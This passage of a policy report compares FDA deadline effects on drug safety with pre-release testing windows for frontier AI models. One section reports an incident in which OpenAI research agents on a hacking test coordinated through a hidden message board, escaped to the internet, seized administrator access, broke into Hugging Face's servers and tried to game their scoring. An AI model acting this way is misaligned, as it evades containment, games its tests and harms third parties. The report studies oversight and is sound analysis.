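| Safety alerts | 247 | 1.7 (number of alerts) | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stopped selling a dosage form | 337 | 1.5 (odds) | 0.8 to 2.9 |

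An odds ratio of 3.3 is large. If five in every 100 comparison drugs later received a boxed warning, the same ratio would imply about 15 in every 100 near-deadline drugs. The figure for withdrawals is larger still, but very few drugs are ever withdrawn, and the interval of 1.5 to 32 is too wide to establish much beyond the direction of the effect. The dosage-form result is compatible with no effect.

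Carpenter and colleagues also paired near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, using two matching methods. The results varied somewhat with the method, but near-deadline drugs did not do significantly better in any of the checks. A later count, summarized by Patient Care Online, found that 71 of 222 new drugs and biologics approved between 2001 and 2010 had a safety event after approval, and that events were more common among those approved near a regulatory deadline. Many of these products were probably also in the 2012 sample, so the two results are not fully independent.

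### Hard cases or hurried ones?

A reviewer may finish early if nothing in the file is worrying, but may debate an ambiguous heart signal with colleagues until the deadline. If the drug later turns out to harm the heart, the late approval and the safety problem have a common cause, and the deadline may not have contributed to the harm. Adjusting for disease and priority status helps only a little, because one drug's trial results can be far more worrying than another's even when both treat the same disease.

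But the simple version of this objection fits the standard drugs poorly. Under the ten-month deadline, the 2012 estimates show no approvals in months 8 and 9, and apparently very few before that. Most standard drugs in the comparison group must therefore have taken longer than ten months. If long reviews were a sign of dangerous drugs, this group should have had the worst safety record, but the drugs approved near the deadline had a worse one. The deadline effect on the three safety outcomes was also similar for priority and standard drugs.

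This still doesn't prove that rushing caused the harm. Many of the slower drugs had probably gone through a second review cycle, after the company answered the FDA's objections or supplied new data, so the comparison may partly be between applications approved on the first attempt and revised ones. That would suggest that more evidence makes drugs safer, which is plausible, but it wouldn't show that two more weeks with the same evidence would have helped.

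A better test is whether the total number of safety problems rose. Suppose the FDA approves 100 drugs in a year, 40 of them near the deadline. Seven of the 40 later get boxed warnings, as do three of the other 60. The odds ratio is about 4, larger than the published one. If the deadline only meant that the difficult drugs were approved near it, there would have been ten warnings without the deadline too. If rushing more than doubled the risk for the 40, there might have been only five without it. The odds ratio is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing the total number of warnings with and without the deadline.

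Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues compared totals in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* and found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after PDUFA. The result somewhat favours the sorting explanation, but an analysis with few warnings could easily miss a moderate rise. The FDA also had more reviewers after 1992, and their work may have prevented about as many problems as the deadlines caused.

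Nardinelli and Lanthier later joined Schick, Miller and colleagues in a study of small-molecule drugs that companies had submitted since late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 (*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, 2017). They found that serious safety events were more common among drugs that had priority review or a boxed warning from the start. Most other easily measured information from the review was not linked to these events. They concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee them with the data they currently get. If so, giving reviewers a few more weeks to read would prevent few of these events. But a deadline would be most likely to cut short reviewers' doubts and half-finished arguments about a label, which are hard to measure.

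Random assignment would come closest to settling the matter. The FDA could give a random half of its applications a ten-month deadline and the rest a 12-month one, then compare the safety records of all the drugs in each group, regardless of when it approved them. Comparing drugs submitted shortly before and after the 1997 change from 12 months to ten would approximate this experiment. But withdrawals are so rare that even a sizeable effect might not show up among the few dozen drugs submitted in a year or two.

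On balance, the evidence is strong that deadlines cause bunching, but only suggestive that bunching makes drugs less safe. The safety evidence is good enough to worry about, though the size of the harm is largely unknown.

### Rushing at the end of the year

Officials also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 US approvals between 1980 and 2016 and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 18.6 percent of the total, about two and a half times the share of an average month. Its share was 15.1 percent in the United States and 21.1 percent elsewhere. The last ten or so days of each month also had 45 to 50 percent more approvals than the earlier ten-day periods.

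None of these agencies had a formal calendar-year target that Cohen and colleagues knew of, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. They therefore attribute the surges to staff wanting to finish pending work before a natural break. The pattern around holidays fits this explanation. In the week before Thanksgiving, approvals rose only in the United States. Before the Lunar New Year, they rose in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe.

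Drugs approved in December also had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects, in both the United States and the European Union. With the fullest set of controls, the US estimate is only marginally significant, while the European one is more statistically significant. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the increase is clear in the United States, at more than 20 percent, and weaker in Europe, at about 8 percent. The December drugs did worse in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month, as one would expect if busy reviewers were less thorough.

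The hard-case explanation is weaker here, because a drug doesn't become harder to review in December. December drugs were also no more novel than others, chemically or in how they worked, and hadn't spent longer under review, which suggests that agencies weren't saving difficult files for the end of the year. Companies might instead time their weakest applications to come due in a busy month. To test this, Cohen and colleagues looked at the US drugs that would have been due in December if the FDA had kept to its timetable. These drugs did not have more adverse effects than others, so the problem seems to lie with drugs that the agency actually approved in December, for whatever reason.

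Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure of safety, since a widely used drug will generate more of them than an obscure one. The US results held after adjustment for market size, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study also lacked data on when agencies rejected drugs, so it can't show whether rejections surged in December too.

Cohen and colleagues still estimated the possible harm. With about 77 December approvals a year, 1,200 reports for a typical drug and a 20 percent increase, there would be roughly 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6 percent of US reports involve a death, so that would mean some 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. These totals rest on the assumptions that haste caused the whole increase and that the drugs caused every reported death. They also leave out the patients who benefited from getting the drugs sooner, and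 the researchers don't claim to know whether the net effect was good or bad.

One remedy they suggest is to limit approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11 months. Another is to hold any drug approved during a rush until it gets a second look in January. Abolishing formal deadlines would not be enough, because these surges happen without them. The same paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2021, points to similar spikes outside drug regulation, in patent decisions, court rulings, sales and government spending.

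### Recent staff losses, devices and reactors

RBC Capital Markets reported that the FDA missed more review deadlines in late 2025, which fits the older evidence on staffing. If 100 extra staff once shortened reviews by 3.3 months, losing 100 might lengthen them. But that estimate comes from the years up to 2000, when the drug centre was much smaller, and new staff may take years to replace the knowledge of those who leave. One quarter of missed deadlines is also too little evidence to tell whether the cause was the loss of reviewers, delayed inspections or a run of difficult applications.

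The effect on safety will take longer to see. Boxed warnings and withdrawals often come years after approval, so drugs approved in 2025 and 2026 can't yet provide a fair comparison. An understaffed agency could keep its standards and miss more deadlines, or it could meet its deadlines by reviewing less carefully. The agency would look better in a count of late decisions if it reviewed less carefully.

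Carpenter and colleagues did not analyse medical devices, so their odds ratios shouldn't be applied to devices. Device decisions do bunch near the deadline, with more than half of the premarket approval decisions for fiscal year 2024 coming in the last three days of the 180-day goal. Finding out whether those devices are less safe would require linking each decision date to later recalls and injuries. A decision on day 179 may also follow many months of extra work by the company while the clock was stopped.

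Reactor reviews offer far less to study, because the NRC decides on only a handful of new reactors in a decade and serious accidents are too rare to use as a measure of review quality. Researchers could instead count the questions reviewers ask, the findings they reopen or the design changes that follow the permit. The Kemmerer review finished well ahead of schedule, which at least shows that reviewers don't always use all the time they have.

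### What this predicts for AI testing

If governments fix a testing window for frontier models, much of the work will probably bunch at the end. The tasks most at risk are those that come last, such as repeating a surprising result, attacking a revised safeguard and writing up the findings clearly enough for the developer to act on them. Setting an earlier internal deadline for the main experiments might help, much as the FDA's timetable does. The staffing evidence also suggests that a body with twice as many testers could do more in 30 days, although some experiments take the same time however many people work on them.

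The prediction about safety is weaker. The incentive problem at the FDA arises because approval completes the reviewer's task, makes the applicant happy and counts as output. CAISI and UK AISI don't approve models, so their staff can't finish their work sooner by approving one. A hurried tester is more likely to produce a thin report, and the harm then depends on whether the developer is reassured by the absence of bad findings.

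AI testers run many of their experiments during the review window, so shortening it reduces the evidence they can gather as well as the time they have to deliberate. This could make a tight deadline more harmful for AI than for drugs, but the drug studies can't establish that because none of them varied how much evidence the reviewers had.

Measuring the effect directly would require a record of when testers gained access to each model, when the developer released it, and what dangerous capabilities or broken safeguards were found afterwards. Even a complete record would be too small for a precise estimate for now. CAISI's evaluations numbered only in the dozens in May 2026, and data on 337 drugs could only narrow the odds ratio for withdrawals to between 1.5 and 32.

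## How much time outside testers have had with frontier models

Nobody keeps a public register of how long outside testers have had with each model. Anyone who wants to know must look through test reports, official letters and news stories, many of which leave out the number of days.

### From six months to a few days

In autumn 2024, Anthropic gave the US and British institutes early access to an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes tested its knowledge of biology, its hacking and programming skills, and its safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their joint results four weeks later. They also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and published the results in December, about two weeks after its release. Both reports describe their findings as preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources, but neither gives the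 length of access.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but that some testers of o3 would get less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation helps with tests that a computer can run and score by itself, but probably helps less with elicitation.

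METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, has published how long it had with some models. It got access to o3 about three weeks before its release in April 2025, and to GPT-5 about four weeks before its release that August. With o3, METR tested an earlier version of the model using fairly simple tools, and expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores. With GPT-5, OpenAI also let METR read some of the model's reasoning and answered questions about its development, which may have helped METR more than the additional week.

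METR's three weeks with o3 are compatible with the Financial Times report, since OpenAI could have given different groups different amounts of time. In that case, o3 had no single testing window, and a developer could truthfully quote the longest one.

For the newest models, public sources document who got access better than how long they had it. For example, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed early access to GPT-6 Astra in his letter to Parliament, but the passages that Mint relays contain no dates, so the testing could have lasted two days or two months.

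| Model | Outside testers | Access before release | Kind of access or stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Testers described by the Financial Times | About six months | Some dangerous capabilities found only after two months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (2024) | US and UK institutes | Length not stated | Capabilities and safeguards; limited time and resources |
| o1 (2024) | US and UK institutes | Length not stated | Capabilities; limited time and resources |
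| o3 (2025) | Some testers, according to the Financial Times | Less than a week | – |
| o3 (2025) | METR | About three weeks | Earlier version of the model, simple tools |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | About four weeks | Included some of the model's reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK AISI | Length not stated | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | UK AISI | None before its launch to US organisations | – |

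The table is too incomplete to show a trend. The reported fall from six months to a few days comes from one newspaper's sources, while METR's window grew slightly between o3 and GPT-5. The table does show that four weeks is one of the longer testing windows of known length since 2024.

OpenAI may be moving towards having outside evaluators work within the company for longer. The commentator Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls its new evaluators "somewhat embedded". An evaluator who follows a model through its development could learn a lot before the final version exists, so the last few weeks would matter less. But as the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out, the companies can limit such evaluators' access or stop using them, so their time with a model is no more guaranteed than METR's was.

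### What CAISI's agreements promise

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US testing agreements in August 2024. The announcement promised access to major new models before and after release but mentioned no minimum number of days. CAISI had renegotiated both agreements by May 2026, when it announced three newer ones. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson describes the two older partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memorandums of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do and usually aren't binding.

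If all of the roughly 40 evaluations CAISI had done by then came after the first agreements, it averaged about two a month. Some of those evaluations were of models already on the market, so there must have been fewer pre-release testing windows than evaluations, and the count doesn't measure how long each window lasted.

The center has since stopped publishing reports. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI would probably keep testing models for the government but might no longer share its findings with the public, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By November, the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still wasn't publishing, according to the Associated Press.

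The center also lacked a permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money. With the president's backing, the center could more easily persuade a developer to wait another week for testing, but it could also face pressure to finish early if the White House wanted the model released.

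### Thirty days before the trusted partners get the model

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route for government testing alongside the CAISI agreements. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order was giving a new group the work CAISI already did.

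The benchmark is a secret set of tests that measure what a model can do in cyber operations. The agencies also set the threshold that the NSA director applies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The government may share the results with developers where it sees fit. A model dangerous only in biology would fall outside this process, because the threshold concerns cyber capabilities.

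The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is the first trusted partner. The developer and the government then choose the rest together, to strengthen critical infrastructure before more people can use the model.

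The 30 days therefore count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 12 April. A full 30 days of government access would begin on 30 January, 72 days before the public release. The order sets no terms for the government's access during the last 42 of those days. If the testers keep the model, they can continue testing while the trusted partners use it. If they must return it on 1 March, their findings could be six weeks old when the public gets the model, and the developer may have changed its safeguards since.

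The 30 days in this rule is a maximum, so in the example access from 26 February would comply too. News reports often shorten the rule. The television station KEYT described the order as asking companies to submit models "30 days before release", which makes it sound as if testers will get a month. A minimum would need words such as "at least 30 days", or a rule that the developer can't release the model until the testers have finished, and the order contains neither.

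A maximum mainly protects the developer, because it limits how much delay the government can ask for. That protection is weak because, under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States. A developer whose model was still with the testers on day 45 could not sue under the order.

The order also doesn't require testers to finish anything by day 30. Section 3 mentions no report, recommendation or decision at the end of the access period, so the 30 days are better understood as a limit on early access than as a review clock.

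The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing also covers "preclearance", a requirement that developers get the government's consent before release. The disclaimer limits what officials can claim under section 3, but it doesn't remove their powers under other laws, such as export controls.

The agencies may also struggle to use the time they get. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Testers tend to spend the first days of access connecting the model to their test systems and checking that it works, so a short-staffed team given ten days might have only a week for experiments.

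### The framework that few people have seen

The 60 days ended on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed invited companies on Tuesday 4 August. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration had no plans to publish the text and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

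Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the exact benchmark tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and hostile governments might learn from a published threshold which capabilities worry the NSA. But Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself isn't classified. The government could publish the normal length of access, who may extend it and what the developer gets in return without revealing any test questions.

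Parts of the text have leaked. According to people who described the briefings in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". A company with the third- or fourth-best model might not know whether the framework applies to it, and the answer could change when a rival releases a better one. "National security risks" also sounds broader than the order's cyber threshold, though it is hard to tell without the full text whether the drafters intended that.

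The definition leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. A company can switch off a closed model or repair its safeguards after release, but it can't recall an open model, so the safety case for testing open models before release is arguably stronger. The exclusion may do less harm while the best closed models remain ahead of the best open ones, since the government will already have seen similar capabilities in the closed models.

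Critics with quite different politics disliked the secrecy, which prevents them from checking whether the government follows its own rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported the objection of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, that a rulebook for protecting the public can't work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, predicted something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. He called the plan a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

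The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that outsiders can't judge the quality of the benchmarks or see which organisations helped to shape the framework. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials haven't briefed may decide not to take part because they know too little about the terms. A voluntary scheme needs developers to sign up, so this secrecy could reduce the number of models that testers see.

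It emerged the following week that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read a draft and jointly asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference. The White House agreed, according to Politico's reporting in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups and compares the results. This is fairly harmless if the groups are a few hundred employees. But if they include a million ordinary customers, many people could be using a new model before its official release, and perhaps before the government's testers have finished with it.

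In August, the administration was also still working on testing standards and on the roles of NIST and CISA, even though it had declared the framework complete. Later announcements dealt with other kinds of oversight. In October, the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Incident reports can help testers decide what to look for in the next model, but they come after something has gone wrong.

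The companies that signed a White House accord in September have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee will assess their compliance, and they want it to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report. Auditors may get to know a company's models well, but these commitments don't set how many days anyone gets with a model before release.

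### The request to test in America first

In late September 2026, Politico revealed the request that US testers see new models before UK AISI. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, and traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. All three sources are anonymous, but the US official defended the request instead of denying it, so it is fairly certain that the request was made.

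The official's reason was that the US government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners got access. This makes some sense, because if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, every additional organisation that holds it is another place it could leak from. The official also described the practice as existing policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's history of routine early access, unless US testers had already been going first without anyone outside noticing.

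The British testers could lose most of their time by going second. In the earlier example, US access runs from 30 January to 1 March and the public release is on 12 April. If UK AISI gets the model when the US period ends, it has 42 days. If the developer skips the trusted partners and releases the model to everyone on 1 March, UK AISI gets no time before release. In 2024 the American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly, which let them compare results before either model came out. Testing in sequence loses some of that benefit and makes the second tester's window depend on how quickly the first one works.

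Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on access to Mythos 5.1 beyond the first US organisations, according to enikos.gr. UK AISI might therefore have had to wait even if nobody had singled it out, so it is hard to tell from this case what effect the request had.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Reuters's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) says the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the change followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. UK AISI's access therefore narrowed and widened again within weeks, through private conversations between officials and companies. The evidence for the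 reversal is one newspaper's account, and the reversal allows the institute to receive models without guaranteeing it any number of days with them.

### How voluntary the arrangement is

Executive Order 14409 does not legally require developers to share their models. CNBC reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic would need government approval for their lists of early users. A White House official replied that participation was "voluntary" and that the government did not approve releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. If CNBC was right, a company could decide whether to release a model but would not fully control who got early access. The order also sets no criteria for choosing partners, so the choices are hard to contest. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

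The companies also know that the government can restrict their models outside the order. In June, export controls forced Anthropic, which had fallen out with the government, to switch off its best models, Mythos and Fable, for 18 days. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind before a launch. Anthropic's experience made the request harder to refuse. Neither episode proves that OpenAI or Anthropic shared models with testers out of fear, but any sensible company lawyer would have pointed out the risk.

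The government is also a large customer. In spring 2026, a federal designation impeded agencies that wanted to use Anthropic's models, and the White House was drafting guidance to let them get around it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials were also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI systems used by federal, state and local government, according to two people cited in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Under such a plan, a company that wanted to sell to those customers would have to accept testing, even though the order calls it voluntary. The administration has not confirmed any link between purchasing and participation in the framework, according to Campus Technology, so for now procurement is a plausible but undocumented source of pressure.

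Some of the laboratories' cooperation is probably willing. OpenAI publicly asked for CAISI to be strengthened, and the laboratories had been sharing models for more than a year before the export-control episode. The laboratories also have some bargaining power, as the concession on A/B testing shows. The pressure on them has critics within the president's circle, too. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the strategy of winning through innovation.

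The arrangement looks voluntary in law but much less so in practice for the few companies with the strongest models and the most to lose. A smaller developer that never got a briefing can probably ignore it. Informal pressure may persuade a company to hand over a model, but it gives testers no rule to cite when they need another ten days. Officials can also apply pressure in the opposite direction, as UK AISI found. In November, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that would replace this pressure with a legal duty to give the NSA access before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

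## What would start and restart the clock for an AI model

A law requiring developers to give testers access before release would still need to specify when the review period begins. The FDA starts the clock once it has a complete application for the drug the company intends to sell. But a frontier model may still be changing on launch day, and its developer may already have used it for months.

Under drug law, a company may not sell a drug without approval, but the review clock starts when the company applies, regardless of when it plans to start selling. An AI law could likewise start the clock when a developer submits a model and prohibit a specified act until the review ends. Without such a prohibition, officials have to count back from a planned release date, as Executive Order 14409 does, and the developer can change that date.

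### From the end of training to the public launch

The end of training looks like the closest match to a finished drug, but it may be hard to identify. After the first long training run, developers usually fine-tune the model on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. They may do more of both after launch. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that one model can also branch into several variants for different jobs. A clock that began when training ended would give testers a fairly stable model, but the developer would choose the start date.

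A compute threshold is easier to check. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer will usually know before training starts whether it will cross that line, so officials could get months of notice. But the model may be only half-trained when it crosses the threshold, and compute is a rough guide to what the finished model can do. A smaller model built with better methods might be more dangerous than a larger one. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

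Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act (U.S. Senate, 2026) uses capability instead. It covers models that do well, or "could be modified to" do well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. The modification wording is useful because it covers dangerous abilities that safeguards currently hide. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies, so part of the review must happen before the clock can start. Compute could determine which models need those early tests, and the results which ones need a full review.

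Release to trusted partners gives a firmer date, since the partners can confirm when they received the model. The U.S. House of Representatives bill treats this as deployment, except when a model is given to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. Without the exception, sending a model to testers would count as deploying it. A clock tied only to partner release would not start if a developer released its model directly to the public, so the rule would have to start the clock at partner release or public release, whichever comes first.

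Public launch is the easiest event to observe, but it is the worst one for starting the clock because the model is already out. Obernolte's bill requires a report on the model's risks "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer could publish the report and the model at the same time. A June draft had the same rule, which largely matched recent state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Warner's bill would instead require developers to give the NSA access at least 21 days before a model enters interstate or foreign commerce, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

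### An attack by a model nobody planned to release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model was mainly responsible, and OpenAI had no plans to release it.

The trouble began well before the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. On 26 May an agent reached the internet through the store, and on 26 June agents gained administrator access to the store itself. OpenAI rebuilt it after an outage, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board there. On 11 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

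Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI over six days to investigate the agents' behaviour, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, put the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of May and June comes mainly from the company.

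A clock triggered by release to partners or the public would never have started for this model. One triggered by internal deployment might not have started either, because the first note appeared during training and the attack happened during an evaluation, and a developer could reasonably argue that neither counts as deployment.

A compute threshold would probably have made the model subject to review, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But a 30-day review that began on 12 May would have ended on 11 June, about two weeks before the agents got administrator access. Reviewers might have spotted the early signs and asked for changes, or they might have finished on time without asking for any.

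The tests were part of the hazard because OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. Government testers often ask for fewer safeguards too. A rule against using a model until its review ends would have to exempt such tests, since the review depends on them. It would therefore make sense to check the security of the test environment before the tests begin, regardless of when the main clock starts.

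### Reviewing a model before its developer uses it

The case for reviewing models before internal deployment is that the riskiest versions may never be released. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give their own staff models with fewer safeguards. Those models may also be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators to require more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

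California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, already call for large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, developers must also send officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively" and that officials don't receive the test data behind the summaries. The developer does the review itself, and its staff can start using the model without waiting for any outside body.

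Suppose five engineers try a new model on Monday. On Friday they let it edit the company's code, and a month later 2,000 employees rely on it. It isn't obvious which day the company deployed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an early report on internal deployment (2025), found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined could be read to cover more than public or commercial release, but a broader definition doesn't supply a date. Lawmakers could instead tie the clock to specific permissions, such as the first time a model can change important code or start a training run without a person approving each step. Those events would be easier to check in the company's records, though the rule would still cover many ordinary research tools.

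The most serious objection is the burden on research. A model that helps design experiments is doing useful work for the company while also helping to develop the next model, so a strict rule could delay legitimate research. OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several new research models in May and June alone. If each had to sit idle for 30 days, the company would lose a lot of time and the testers would soon have a queue. Enforcement would also be difficult. Outsiders can't see which models a company runs internally, so a developer that skipped the review might never be caught unless an employee reported it.

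Continuous access avoids some of these problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the kind of access to systems, staff and documents that employees have. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended, and would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers, including their internal use of models, and report at least every six months. The bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026, when Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

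The first note on OpenAI's message board came 60 days before the commands on Hugging Face's servers, so either reporting schedule could have missed the whole episode. The value of embedded evaluators would depend on whether they could raise an alarm between reports, and Charnock and colleagues do ask for clear escalation procedures. Someone would also have to recognise the problem. An OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI estimates that its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate in hindsight, but it suggests that constant monitoring suits internal risks better than a review clock does. A review clock makes more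 sense for the first release outside the company, because that release has a date that can be delayed.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Even with a clear starting date, testers may spend the review period on a version of the model that is never released. They often receive a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in training. METR's test of o3, for example, used an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

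Suppose testers get a checkpoint on 2 March for a launch on 1 April. Training ends on 16 March, and on 24 March the developer adds a classifier that screens requests and answers. The testing window is 30 days by the usual definition, but the testers have had the final model for 16 of those days and the complete product for 8.

Testers can still use the early days to set up their tools and learn where the model is strong. How far the results carry over depends on what changed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how readily its models compromised infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. These are the company's own measurements, and a determined attacker might get around such protections. But if the surrounding software can make that much difference, a test result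 describes a model in a particular set-up and is hard to use when the report omits that set-up.

### How the FDA handles a changed product

When a company changes an approved drug, the FDA matches its review to the size of the change instead of starting over. For a major change, such as a new manufacturing process that could affect the drug's quality, the company files a supplement to its original application and waits for approval. For some moderate changes, the company notifies the agency and can ship the changed drug after 30 days if the agency hasn't objected. The company lists minor changes in an annual report. It can also strengthen a warning on the label as soon as the FDA receives the supplement, so that patients don't have to wait for better safety information. The clock for a supplement can also be shorter. The agency's goal is to review a manufacturing change that needs prior approval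 in four months, compared with ten for a standard new drug.

A company that sells a device through the 510(k) route must make a new submission if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly changes what the device is for. The company is the first to judge whether a change is that important. This works tolerably for a pump that changes every few years, but it is awkward for software retrained every few months.

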